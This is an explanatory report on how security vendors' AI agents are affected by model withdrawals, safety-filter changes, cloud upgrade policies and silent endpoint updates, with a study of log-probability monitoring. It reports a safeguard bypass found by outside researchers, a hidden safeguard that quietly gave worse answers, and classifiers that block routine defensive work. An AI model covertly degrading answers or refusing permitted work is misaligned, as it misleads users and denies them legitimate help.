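Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, withdrew it from every customer that Friday evening because of a government order, and brought it back on 1 July with a stricter filter. A security vendor using Fable 5 would have lost the model, then regained it under the same name with more requests blocked.

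### Three days from release to withdrawal

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic gave only to a small group of vetted organisations for defensive security work. Soon after the release, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. It required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

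The order did not cover American citizens, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic therefore switched both models off for all users. The check would be especially hard for a security agent, because its requests carry a key that identifies the vendor's account, not the analysts who will read the answers.

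Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded when his own access ended. He could still use the model at 9:01 pm Eastern time, and he then ran a script that sent it a greeting about once a minute. The model responded at 9:57 pm, but the next attempt failed at 9:59 pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived.

Willison had read Anthropic's statement by 9:01 pm, so for him this was not a silent update. But he had only about an hour's notice on a Friday night, when it was three in the morning in Berlin.

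Products built on Fable 5 also lost access to it. GitHub (2026) suspended the model the same day throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, but kept the other Claude models. Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds lost Fable 5 too, so a second cloud host would not have helped, although one could have caught some of Anthropic's serving faults in 2025.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day. Customers of the three cloud hosts got it back soon afterwards, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

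### What the calling software received

Willison's script received a 404 ("not found") error. Anthropic's message said that Fable 5 was not available and named Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, as the alternative. Unlike a person reading the message, an agent can switch to it only if its programmers prepared for the model's disappearance.

An agent without a fallback model stops working. Suppose the invented vendor with 1,000 customers, each with 200 alerts a day, ran such an agent on Fable 5, and nobody noticed the errors until 8 a.m. on Monday. In those 58 hours, about 480 alerts would go unread for each customer. At the earlier rate of 100 real attacks a day across all customers, the unread alerts would include about 240 attacks in total.

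An agent that automatically switches to a fallback model keeps working, but a different model judges every alert. If that model makes false isolations in 2% of cases instead of 0.5%, each customer has four a day instead of one. Over the roughly 18 days without Fable 5, that adds up to 54,000 extra across the vendor's customers. A dashboard that counted only completed verdicts would show normal service throughout.

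The vendor could also have an operator choose the replacement. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) describes a smaller fault on 16 July, when an average of 1.4% of Fable 5 requests in Copilot failed over four and a half hours, with a peak of about 31%. Users could avoid the fault by selecting another model or "Auto". This works well when someone is already using the model. A security vendor would need a person on call, but if that person decided within an hour, only about eight alerts per customer would have to wait. The operator would still be guessing unless the vendor had already tested the alternatives.

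Developers can set Anthropic's API to retry a declined request on another model, but this probably would not have helped on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, only a decline by a safety classifier triggers the retry. The API returns rate-limit, overload and server errors to the caller. A request to a withdrawn model does not produce a classifier decline, so the vendor's own code would probably have had to handle the 404 error.

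### The stricter filter

Fable 5 was already difficult to use for security work before the withdrawal. Its launch filter diverted cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic expected fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. As with OpenAI's filters, an average over all users is a poor guide to how often defenders are affected. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that the service had diverted his routine incident-response, detection and forensic tasks. In SecurityWeek's *Industry Reactions to Claude Fable 5*, Varin Khera of the security company SECStrike.ai said that ordinary defensive terms often set off the filter in his company's tests.

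Anthropic had also launched the model with a hidden safeguard that could give users worse answers when they asked for help building powerful AI models. After criticism, Anthropic made these interventions visible and called the hidden version "the wrong tradeoff", according to an announcement that Willison reproduced. The company had used the same words in April about Claude Code's effort setting.

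The version that returned in July had a new safety classifier, trained to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, the service notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. A security vendor would need to know the rate of extra false alarms to plan its fallback capacity, but the announcement doesn't give it.

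Software that calls the API has to arrange the switch to Opus 4.8 itself. Otherwise it receives a refusal in the form of a successful response with a field marking it as refused. An agent that monitored only errors would have detected the withdrawal immediately but missed the stricter filter. Anthropic therefore advises developers to count refusals separately and compare that count with the number of answers a fallback model supplied.

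The model name in the request, claude-fable-5, did not change, so an agent that kept retrying it would have started working again in July without anyone deciding that it should. It would also have been running with a new filter that the agent's vendor had never tested.

### Why Anthropic blocks harmless requests

Some of the false alarms are intentional. Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this range of requests the safety margin. Only requests that look clearly safe get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

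To illustrate the tradeoff with invented numbers, suppose a million security requests include 1,000 harmful ones. A classifier gives each request a risk score and blocks those above a threshold.

| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| High (small margin) | 950 | 1%, or about 10,000 |
| Low (large margin) | 990 | 5%, or about 50,000 |

The larger margin stops 40 more harmful requests but blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones, or about 1,000 for each additional harmful request stopped. That can still be worthwhile, because one working attack on widely used software could harm thousands of organisations, while a blocked programmer may lose only a few minutes.

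The margin also limits the damage when somebody gets around the classifier. Anthropic argues that most techniques for doing so are narrow and unlock only requests inside the margin, which are unlikely to be dangerous. It puts Amazon's technique in this group because several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, found the same software flaws in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) covers an open letter in which outside security experts agreed that other models had the same ability. Anthropic also presents the margin as a necessary tradeoff for making the model's other abilities widely available.

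Much of the disruption from the new filter affects defenders. In a post after the model's return, Anthropic classed log analysis, security operations centre work, threat hunting and incident response as benign. It does not intend to block them and regards any block as probably a false positive. But attack commands in a security agent's requests could still trigger the classifier. Anthropic says it still blocks "a large fraction" of requests for some other work that mostly helps defenders, such as finding flaws that existing tools can already find.

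Anthropic said the technique in Amazon's report exposed only routine defensive work, yet the company responded with a classifier that blocks more harmless requests. Other reports of ways around the filter could have the same result, and a security vendor cannot predict when they will arrive.

### Reported effects and later adjustments

No security vendor appears to have publicly reported an agent outage caused by the withdrawal. This is only weak evidence that withdrawals are harmless, because Fable 5 was three days old and few vendors would have moved a product to it. Anthropic also required 30-day retention of customer data for the model, which is difficult for companies that handle other organisations' logs to accept. Losing a model that vendors had used for a year could do much more damage.

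*SANS Threat Analysis Rundown in Review* (O'Connor, 2026) comes closest to reporting effects. O'Connor spent weeks testing Fable 5 with the threat researcher Thomas Roccia. Requests with even a hint of cybersecurity went to Opus 4.8, as did some unrelated ones. The review does not distinguish the launch filter from the July one, and its examples concern code rather than alerts. The blocked investigation at Hugging Face in July may be a more direct case, but only if Fable was one of the models that refused.

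O'Connor and Roccia thought the export controls had probably hurt defenders more than attackers, because capable attackers already combined several models and would not apply for an export licence. This is plausible, but neither they nor the open letter's signatories measured the effect on either group.

Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter first, on 7 August, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). With the 1 September release of Fable 5.1, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs* specifies that this figure is Anthropic's average for Claude Code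 sessions, compared with the previous Fable 5 safeguards. Most of those sessions probably involve ordinary programming, so an agent that reads attack logs could get a smaller reduction.

Loosening the filter also changes an agent's behaviour. Suppose the filter sent 40% of a vendor's real attack alerts to Opus 4.8 before the adjustment and 16% after it. Fable would then assess an additional 24% of these alerts, and the vendor would need to recheck any isolation rule it had tuned to how Opus 4.8 responds.

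### Testing a fallback before it is needed

OpenAI could end the GPT-4o episode by restoring the previous version. In June 2026, Anthropic had a working model but could not legally serve it to everyone, and no customer could postpone the change. Pinning keeps a version fixed only while someone is allowed to run it. Even after the controls ended, customers could not return to the 9 June configuration, because the new classifier was now part of the service. Developers usually announce a model's retirement in advance, which gives vendors time to test a replacement, but in this case vendors had hours at most.

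O'Connor calls a model like this a "revocable dependency" and advises security teams to keep an inventory of the models they use and a substitute for each. Greenberg Traurig notes that a company may have to validate a substitute before switching, and recommends recording when access ended and which model took over. A vendor that waits until after the withdrawal to prepare a substitute has to either run its agent on an untested model or take the agent offline.

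The vendor has to test switching models in the middle of an investigation, as well as running the fallback model on the reference alert set to check that its verdicts are acceptable. Opus 4.8 cannot read Fable 5's reasoning, so Anthropic's API drops it. In the two o'clock example, Opus 4.8 would receive the searches Fable 5 had run but not its note that the "nightly-backup" program needed checking, much as in Claude Code's deletion fault. After a refusal, the API keeps a conversation on the fallback model for about an hour, but doesn't guarantee this. If an analyst took 70 minutes to answer a question, Fable 5 might resume an investigation that Opus 4.8 had been running.

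It is easy to underestimate how much capacity a fallback model needs. If each of the vendor's 200,000 daily alerts takes ten requests, the agents send about 23 requests a second on average. If a filter blocks 5% of them, the fallback normally handles little more than one a second, and a withdrawal would increase its load twentyfold. Anthropic warns that when a fallback model is overloaded, its API returns the refusal without trying the fallback. It also advises developers to configure the fallback separately for subagents (helpers started by the main agent) and for code that retries failed requests, because these can otherwise run without one.

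Vendors should name a fallback model they have tested. Anthropic's default setting selects a model for each category of refusal, and the company can change its selection, which would leave the vendor with a model it has not tested. The fallback also has to remain available when the main model is withdrawn. Mythos 5 could not have replaced Fable 5, because the order covered both. Opus 4.8 remained available only because the order named two models rather than all of Anthropic's. Under a broader order, a vendor would need a model from another developer or an openly published one running on its own machines.

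## Who decides when the model changes: Azure, Microsoft Copilot and CrowdStrike

Cloud hosts usually retire models on dates they published months earlier, while governments rarely force a developer to withdraw one. A customer's say over the replacement depends on how it obtained its agent. A customer that runs its own agent on Microsoft Azure chooses how to upgrade and, within limits, when. A customer of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, mostly receives new models when Microsoft releases them. A customer of a security vendor such as CrowdStrike relies on the vendor to choose and check its models.

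### Three upgrade settings on Azure

To use a model on Azure, a customer creates a deployment, an endpoint tied to one model and version. Microsoft offers three settings for upgrading a standard deployment:

| Setting | While the version is in service | When the version retires |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade once a new default version becomes available | Moves when Microsoft changes the default, with at least two weeks' notice | Moves to the current default |
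| Upgrade once the current version expires | Stays on the chosen version | Moves to the next version automatically |
| Opt out of automatic upgrades | Stays on the chosen version | Stops working and returns errors |

An agent on the default setting can start judging alerts differently at two weeks' notice, but its operator can return to the previous major version until Azure retires it. If the agent is set to upgrade only when its version expires, it behaves consistently for longer, but the operator can't undo the change because the old version is gone. An agent that opts out of automatic upgrades never changes model by itself, and it stops judging alerts if nobody upgrades it before its version retires. The safest course is probably to opt out, test the replacement while both versions are running, and switch by hand some weeks before the retirement date.

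Microsoft's retirement schedule listed 1 October 2026 as the retirement date for all three versions of GPT-4o, with GPT-5.1 as the replacement. An agent set to upgrade at expiry would therefore switch from a 2024 model to one from November 2025 on a date Microsoft chose. An agent that had opted out would get a `410 Gone` error for every request. Deployments with reserved capacity, which Microsoft calls provisioned, also have to be moved by hand. The consultancy Private DevOps pointed out that the deployments most likely to fail on 1 October belonged to the teams that had planned ahead by fixing a version or reserving capacity.

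Microsoft had already retired two of the GPT-4o versions on some deployments on 31 March. (The October date for these versions may apply to other types of deployment.) One customer, Mamidgi, had received the notice by 16 January, at least 74 days earlier (*Replacement Models for Retired Models supporting Assistant API*, 2026). But according to Microsoft's lifecycle policy, GPT-5.1 became available on Azure's regional Standard service only when the upgrade brought it to eight regions. An organisation whose logs had to stay in one region could have tried the new model on Azure's global service, but probably not with its real alerts.

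Microsoft carries out these upgrades region by region. If the invented vendor spread its 1,000 customers evenly over the eight regions, about 125 would change model at a time, and the vendor might notice a problem before it reached the rest. If it served everyone from one region, all 1,000 would change together.

### Notice periods and the limits of pinning

A generally available model on Azure normally lasts 18 months. Microsoft names the replacement about 90 to 120 days before retirement, makes it available for testing on the global service about 90 days before, and emails customers at least 60 days before. Customers with reserved capacity get only about 30 days to test the replacement in their own regions. Microsoft says it names replacements this late because AI improves so quickly that an earlier choice might no longer be the best one.

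Azure emails model retirement notices to the owners of subscriptions with active deployments. When a security vendor owns the subscription, its customers learn of the retirement only if the vendor tells them.

Newer models also have less time between release and retirement. In the schedule as of about May 2026, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 had 18 months, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had about 12. A vendor that tests each version for two months and stops using it a month before retirement would get 15 months of use from the older models and about nine from the newer ones.

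The same schedule listed every Claude model on Azure as a preview. For previews, Microsoft promises only 30 days' notice, warns that even the weights might change, and advises against production use. It can also force an upgrade that the customer cannot decline. A vendor that chose a named Claude version on Azure could therefore have a weaker guarantee than one that chose GPT-5.1.

For generally available models, Microsoft says the weights are fixed and security patches to the serving software do not affect outputs. This is a strong promise about planned changes, but pinning a model version cannot prevent accidental faults like those in Anthropic's serving software in 2025. Microsoft can also retire a model early, with shorter notice, if it finds a security or compliance problem, and it does not extend retirement dates on request.

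Even a vendor that checks retirement dates automatically can misread them, because Microsoft uses "Deprecated" in two ways. In its documentation, a "Deprecated" model still works for existing customers. In the API that reports a model's status, `Deprecated` means the model has already been retired, and `Deprecating` means it still works. A script written from the documentation could therefore treat a retired model as one that will keep working for months.

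The host's retirement dates can also differ from the developer's. Private DevOps reports that in June 2026 OpenAI told developers it would remove six snapshots of GPT-5 and o3 from its API on 11 December. Azure scheduled o3 to retire in October 2026 and the first GPT-5 version in February 2027. On OpenAI's API, software that names one of the six snapshots would fail on the December date, while software that uses a general model name would keep running on a different model, a change that an operator would take longer to notice than a failure.

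### Microsoft 365 Copilot and the agents built on it

*Understanding foundation model changes in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (tannerbriggs, 2025), which Microsoft published in August 2025, describes how the company changes Copilot's models. Microsoft generally releases a new model in phases, starting with one kind of request, such as questions answered from the web, then extending it to others. It may offer the model as an option before making it the default. A selector can also choose a model for each request based on the request's difficulty, so two similar questions may go to different models even when Microsoft has updated nothing.

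Microsoft advised customers against doing a new risk assessment after a model change, reasoning that an update does not change data handling, compliance, customer settings or the surrounding safety systems. It offered documents and support to customers whose own rules require a review.

That reasoning is sound for privacy and compliance, but it omits the main risk for a security agent: the new model may assess the same evidence differently. An agent could keep the same permissions, data and settings and still isolate four times as many machines. Microsoft also stated that the post was not a contractual commitment, and part of it was out of date within a year. In 2025 the company stressed that OpenAI did not handle Copilot customers' data. In July 2026, according to Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), it added a setting that lets Copilot use models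 running on OpenAI's own systems. For eligible customers, the setting would turn on automatically after 15 days unless an administrator opted out.

Organisations can also build declarative agents, which are versions of Copilot with their own instructions and data sources. In January 2026, Microsoft moved these agents to GPT-5.1 by default for all customers. Its notice, reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), required no action from administrators and described no way to keep the old model. Microsoft first published the notice on 10 December 2025, five days before the rollout was due to start, according to PUPUWEB's *Declarative agents model upgrade to GPT-5.1* (2025). Customers got about five weeks' warning only because Microsoft postponed the start twice.

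Microsoft began moving the same agents to GPT-5.2 in mid-March, about six weeks after the GPT-5.1 rollout was due to finish. A company that had spent a month checking its agents on GPT-5.1 would have had about two weeks to rely on the results. According to itelio's *Copilot extensibility*, Microsoft warned that some agents' behaviour "may vary slightly" and suggested that customers check their five to ten most important prompts or uses. This amounts to a small reassessment, which Microsoft's 2025 post had treated as unnecessary.

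Other Copilot notices varied too. When GPT-5 became Copilot's default in late 2025, users could at first switch it on or off, but it later became mandatory, according to PUPUWEB's *GPT-5 becomes the default Copilot model*. Microsoft (2025) announced a new choice of reasoning modes on 4 December, a day after the rollout began, so some users may have received it before the notice. Microsoft has also committed to making OpenAI's latest models available in Copilot within 30 days of their release. A model can be available without being the default, though, and declarative agents moved to GPT-5.1 about two months after its release.

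### What Microsoft discloses about Security Copilot

The notices about declarative agents don't show how Microsoft changes the models in Security Copilot, which is a separate product. Microsoft discloses the most about agents that customers build themselves. In the agent's configuration file, the customer must name the model for each tool that sends a prompt to a language model. The requirement for this value in Microsoft's *Agent Manifest* is "Must be gpt-4.1", so the customer knows which model the tool uses but can't choose another.

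Azure's schedule listed 14 October 2026 as the retirement date for GPT-4.1, with no replacement. If that date also applied inside Security Copilot, Microsoft had to move these agents to another model by then, and their builders had no setting to choose the new model or delay the move. Alternatively, Microsoft could have kept GPT-4.1 running for its own products after that date.

Less information is available about the agents that Microsoft builds. When it introduced GPT-4.1 across Security Copilot in July 2025, Microsoft claimed accuracy improvements of up to 50% "in some scenarios". It did not name the scenarios or say whether accuracy fell in any others. Microsoft's release notes list no further model change up to April 2026. A customer can't tell from the notes whether the product kept the same model for those nine months or Microsoft doesn't list every change.

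Microsoft's FAQs for six of these agents don't include a model version or a policy for announcing a new one. Customers can inspect a map of each run, which shows the title, status, duration and time of each step. If an agent closed a recurring alert on Monday and escalated it on Tuesday, the map could show that the agent took different steps, but not that its model had changed. An audit log records when administrators create, update or delete an agent, but not the changes Microsoft makes to the underlying system.

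Microsoft points out that every action the six agents take can be undone. An analyst can reopen an alert that an agent closed by mistake, but only after someone notices the mistake.

Many more organisations now share this service. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that Security Copilot would become part of Microsoft 365 E5, a subscription for large organisations, at no extra charge (*Get ready for security agents*, 2025). Microsoft (2026) scheduled the rollout to the remaining E5 customers for 20 April to 30 June. It promised these customers 30 days' notice before switching the product on, but its release notes and agent documentation contain no similar promise about replacing the product's model.

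### CrowdStrike's case for using several models

CrowdStrike argues that a security vendor can protect its customers by not relying on a single model. *Deploying the Droids* (2024) describes the company's assistant, Charlotte AI, as more than a dozen small agents, each with its own model and code. One group interprets the user's question, and a router selects which agents handle it. Other agents fetch data or write a search, a validation agent checks the result, and a final agent writes the answer. CrowdStrike says using different models lets its data scientists "limit the ripple effects of unexpected changes in performance" in any one of them.

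The design does make this easier, because the data scientists can test models on each task separately. That gives them a better chance of finding the one that changed, and they can replace it without rebuilding everything else. But CrowdStrike names no models, gives no example of the design containing a model change, and reports no test of what happens when one model gets worse. The post's only performance figure, a speed gain of up to 75% reported by early users, is unrelated to model changes. The post also dates from April 2024, before CrowdStrike announced workflows that can decide whether to contain a device.

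Using several models in sequence can even make a disruption more likely. Suppose an answer passes through five steps and each model has a 2% chance per month of a harmful unannounced change. If all five steps use one model, the chance of trouble in a given month is 2%. With five different models it is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

Each change would affect only one step, which may limit the damage. But if the router starts sending requests to the wrong agents, the answer will be wrong even if the other four models work perfectly.

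Several models give stronger protection when they judge the same alert independently and the majority decides. CrowdStrike doesn't describe such a vote, but it shows why it matters who makes the models. Suppose three models each misjudge 5% of alerts, and an update makes some of them wrong half the time:

| Models affected by the update | Wrong majority verdicts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| One | 5.0% |
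| Two from the same developer | 27.5% |
| All three | 50% |

When the update affects one model, the vote is as reliable as a single unchanged model would have been. When two models share a developer and change together, most of the protection disappears. The calculation assumes that the models' errors are otherwise independent, but models often misjudge the same alerts, so the first two figures are probably too low.

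A host can also withdraw several models from one developer at once. On 31 July, GitHub (2026) announced that it would remove Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and, for most customers, Sonnet 4.6 from its Copilot coding assistant on 1 September. Under a schedule like this, a security agent that used Opus to judge alerts and Sonnet to check the verdicts would lose both on the same day. A vendor that wants diversity needs models from different developers, preferably on different hosts, and CrowdStrike's description doesn't show whether Charlotte AI has such a mix.

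A shared validation agent is another weak point. If the working agents get 5% of answers wrong and the validation agent catches 80% of the errors, 1% of answers reach users with an error. If an update to the validation agent lowers its catch rate to 20%, this rises to 4%, even though the working models haven't changed. CrowdStrike's validation agent checks that an answer is the expected kind and is based on data from CrowdStrike's platform. This should catch an invented machine name, but it may miss a bad judgement based on accurate data, such as correctly reporting the size, time and destination of the two o'clock backup but labelling it as theft.

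### Terms from GitHub and Databricks

GitHub Copilot is a coding tool and does not sort alerts, but its model availability policy for businesses is clearer than those of many security products. In March 2026, GitHub (2026) promised to keep certain models available to business and enterprise customers for 12 months from launch, to allow time for internal security and safety reviews. The first is GPT-5.3-Codex, which will be available until 4 February 2027.

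Without this promise, GitHub can remove a model quickly. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave 25 days' notice that the model would leave Copilot on 1 June, four and a half months before Azure's date for the same model. Other vendors that build on a cloud host can likewise drop a model long before the host does.

GitHub's promise covers customers' ability to select the model, but not the system prompt or the developer's safety filters. In February, OpenAI's filters diverted some requests for this model to GPT-5.2 in its own product. GitHub also planned to enable GPT-5.3-Codex automatically within 60 days for all business and enterprise customers, who would use it until they had approved another model. A company can therefore receive a long-term version it has never reviewed.

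According to its *Generative AI models maintenance policy*, the data company Databricks retires a model three months after notifying users, but customers can keep using the model after that date by moving to an endpoint with reserved capacity. On Azure, reserved capacity doesn't keep a model available past its retirement date.

The published terms differ most in what they promise after the notice arrives:

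| Product | Notice of a model change | Version shown to the customer | Way back to the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, generally available models | Two weeks before a new default, 60 days before retirement | Dated version | Until retirement |
| Azure, preview models | 30 days | Version, where Azure lists one | None after a forced upgrade |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot declarative agents | No fixed period in the 2026 notices | Model name, in the notices | None described |
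| Security Copilot custom agents | None stated | Model name | None described |
| GitHub Copilot long-term models | End date known from the start | Model name | Until the 12 months end |
| Charlotte AI, as described in 2024 | None stated | None stated | None described |

### Clauses a customer could ask for

A customer buying a security agent can try to negotiate better contract terms. The most basic term would require the vendor to record the model's dated version, the cloud host and the system prompt version with every verdict. A vendor on Azure can do this fairly easily, since Azure shows the version of each deployment and the vendor writes the prompt. If a change later proves faulty, the customer can then find and recheck the alerts that the affected version closed. The contract could also require the vendor to pass on the host's retirement notices within a few days.

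The host's schedule limits how much notice a vendor can promise before changing models. On Azure, the vendor can start testing Microsoft's chosen replacement about 90 days before the old model retires. If testing takes 30 days and the vendor wants both versions available for 30 days after the switch, it has 30 days left to warn customers. A contract clause requiring 90 days' notice would force the vendor to pick a replacement before Microsoft does or give up the overlap.

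That overlap is worth asking for because it makes a rollback possible. The contract would need to require the vendor to switch models at least 30 days before the old one retires, and to move a customer back on request during that time. A vendor whose deployments upgrade at expiry can't honour such a clause.

System prompts don't have this constraint. The vendor decides when to edit them, so it could give two weeks' notice of ordinary edits. Same-day notice is more realistic for urgent repairs, since customers would hardly want to wait two weeks for a fix when a prompt is making the agent close alerts about real attacks.

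The most useful clause for agents that isolate machines or disable accounts is probably one that reduces their powers after a change. The agent would only recommend actions until the customer had checked the new version's verdicts and approved its use. This would limit false isolations even after an emergency retirement, when nobody can offer notice or a rollback. It would not stop the agent from overlooking attacks, and analysts would have to carry out urgent isolations themselves until the new version was approved.

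No vendor can honestly promise that verdicts will stay the same, because it doesn't control the developer's safety filters or the host's serving software. It can promise to report the changes it learns of and to limit what the agent does after a change. Small customers may still have to accept standard terms. Microsoft offers support to Copilot customers whose internal rules require a risk review, so one inexpensive step might be to adopt such a rule before negotiating.

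## Monitoring 189 endpoints for unannounced changes

A contract can require a security vendor to report model changes, but the vendor can report only the changes it knows about. One way to look for others is to send the same request to an endpoint at regular intervals and compare the answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints monitored this way between June and December 2025. No provider has confirmed any of them.

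Ordinary health checks can't replace this monitoring because an endpoint can stay online and respond quickly while its answers change, as Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. The model name returned with each answer is only the provider's claim. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine model developers and found no public way to verify, for any of them, that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind an API match the system the developer evaluated.

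### Comparing answers from before and after

Suppose a vendor sends the two o'clock alert to its model ten times on Monday and ten times on Tuesday. The model returns "close" eight times and "isolate" twice on Monday, then "close" four times and "isolate" six times on Tuesday. Testing whether one unchanged model could have produced both sets of answers is known in statistics as a two-sample problem.

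A permutation test is one way to solve this. The vendor pools the 20 answers, splits them at random into two groups of ten many times, and counts how often the groups differ at least as much as Monday's and Tuesday's answers did. In this example, that happens in about 17% of splits, so chance remains a reasonable explanation even though the share of isolations tripled.

Most of this variation comes from the random choice of tokens. Setting the temperature to zero removes that randomness, but some variation remains. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the batch size affects how the arithmetic rounds. The next request may also go to a different type of chip. These differences are tiny, but they can change which of two closely matched tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that token. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever an answer differed from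 yesterday's would therefore raise false alarms all the time.

Some endpoints vary far more than others. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored the open model Kimi K2 at several hosts. The endpoint run by its developer, Moonshot, was stable throughout, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered a change alarm. An alarm on such an unstable endpoint is weak evidence of an update.

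Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied the two-sample approach to whole passages of text. Their test collects about ten continuations of each of 25 Wikipedia snippets from two sources and compares them token by token. If continuations from the same source match each other more often than they match those from the other source, the two sources probably differ. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected alterations such as watermarking and quantization (storing the weights with less precision) with a median probability of 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

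*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found that the test detected quantization of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5%, which is no better than raising alarms at random. It also found large differences between copies of one model even at a reputable host, so some of the 11 deviations may have come from serving software rather than altered weights. Customers might still want to know about such deviations, since serving software can change verdicts too.

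Two other approaches suit security vendors less well. The test in *DiFR* (2025) compares each answer from an API with about 100 answers from a local copy of the model, but a vendor building on Claude or GPT can't obtain such a copy. The earlier *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compared features such as word count and sentiment across thousands of generated texts. This method could tell old OpenAI models apart, but it needs a lot of text. Even with 22,000 texts in each sample, a measure of how predictable the writing was did not detect a 1% increase in the share of texts written by a different model.

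### How log-probability tracking works

A log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a possible next token. A probability of 0.5 becomes −0.69, and 0.01 becomes −4.61. Some APIs return the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the answer, which provides much more information than the answer alone. If an update lowers a token's probability from 0.60 to 0.50, the model will usually still write the same token, but the change will show immediately in the log-probability.

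Chauvin and colleagues track these numbers as follows:

1. Every hour, they send the endpoint a prompt consisting of the letter "x" and request a single token of output, along with the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens.
2. They compare the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. For each token, they calculate the average log-probability in each set. If a response doesn't list a token, they use the lowest value in that response.
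3. They take the difference between the two averages for each token, ignore its sign, and average these differences over all n tokens:

S = (1/n) × Σ |average before − average after|

An invented example with three tokens:

| Next token | Average before | Average after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.40 | −0.70 | 0.30 |
| B | −1.60 | −1.10 | 0.50 |
| C | −2.90 | −2.80 | 0.10 |

Here S = (0.30 + 0.50 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.30.

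Chauvin and colleagues raised an alarm only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its average over a window of 100 values. An S of 1.0 means that the probabilities of the listed tokens typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The example above would not have triggered an alarm. The threshold is this strict because an hourly test at the usual 5% level would produce about 438 false alarms per endpoint per year, or nearly 83,000 across 189 endpoints.

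This threshold suppresses noise, but it can also make the monitor miss small or brief changes. After a change, the newer window gains one altered response an hour, so S rises gradually over a day. A change that moves the log-probabilities by 2.0 on average brings S to 1.0 after 12 hours, but with an average move of 0.9, S never reaches 1.0. A fault that lasted only 16 hours, as Grok's did in July 2025, would fill two-thirds of the window and would need to move the log-probabilities by more than 1.5 for the monitor to detect it.

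Faults that affect only some requests are even harder to detect this way. Anthropic's misrouting in 2025 affected 16% of requests at its peak, and a fault of that size would raise S to only 16% of its full value. It would trigger an alarm only if the wrong servers changed typical probabilities by a factor of about 500.

### Testing the method on altered models

To measure accuracy on known changes, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models, 290 in all. They trained some versions on one to 512 extra conversations, added random noise to the weights of others, and deleted some of the weights in the rest. They then compared log-probability tracking with model equality testing and with a benchmark of 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra.

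They scored each method by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen comparison between an original and an altered model than to a comparison of the original with itself. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
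| Algebra benchmark | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The clearest advantage of log-probability tracking is its low cost. Its confidence interval overlaps with the benchmark's, so it may not be much more accurate overall. But it did better on the smallest changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while the benchmark needed about 6% and model equality testing about 50%. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and makes much smaller changes to a model.

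The yearly costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one answer per prompt per hour. The accuracy figures assume ten new answers per prompt, which take ten hours to collect at that rate. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, and nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can make altered copies of GPT or Claude to check whether the results apply to them.

### The 37 suspected changes

In the field study, Chauvin and colleagues collected more than 1.7 million responses from 10 providers over more than four months. The 37 suspected changes affected 29 endpoints at seven of the providers. The tracking times for all endpoints add up to 42.8 years, so an endpoint had a suspected change about once every 14 months.

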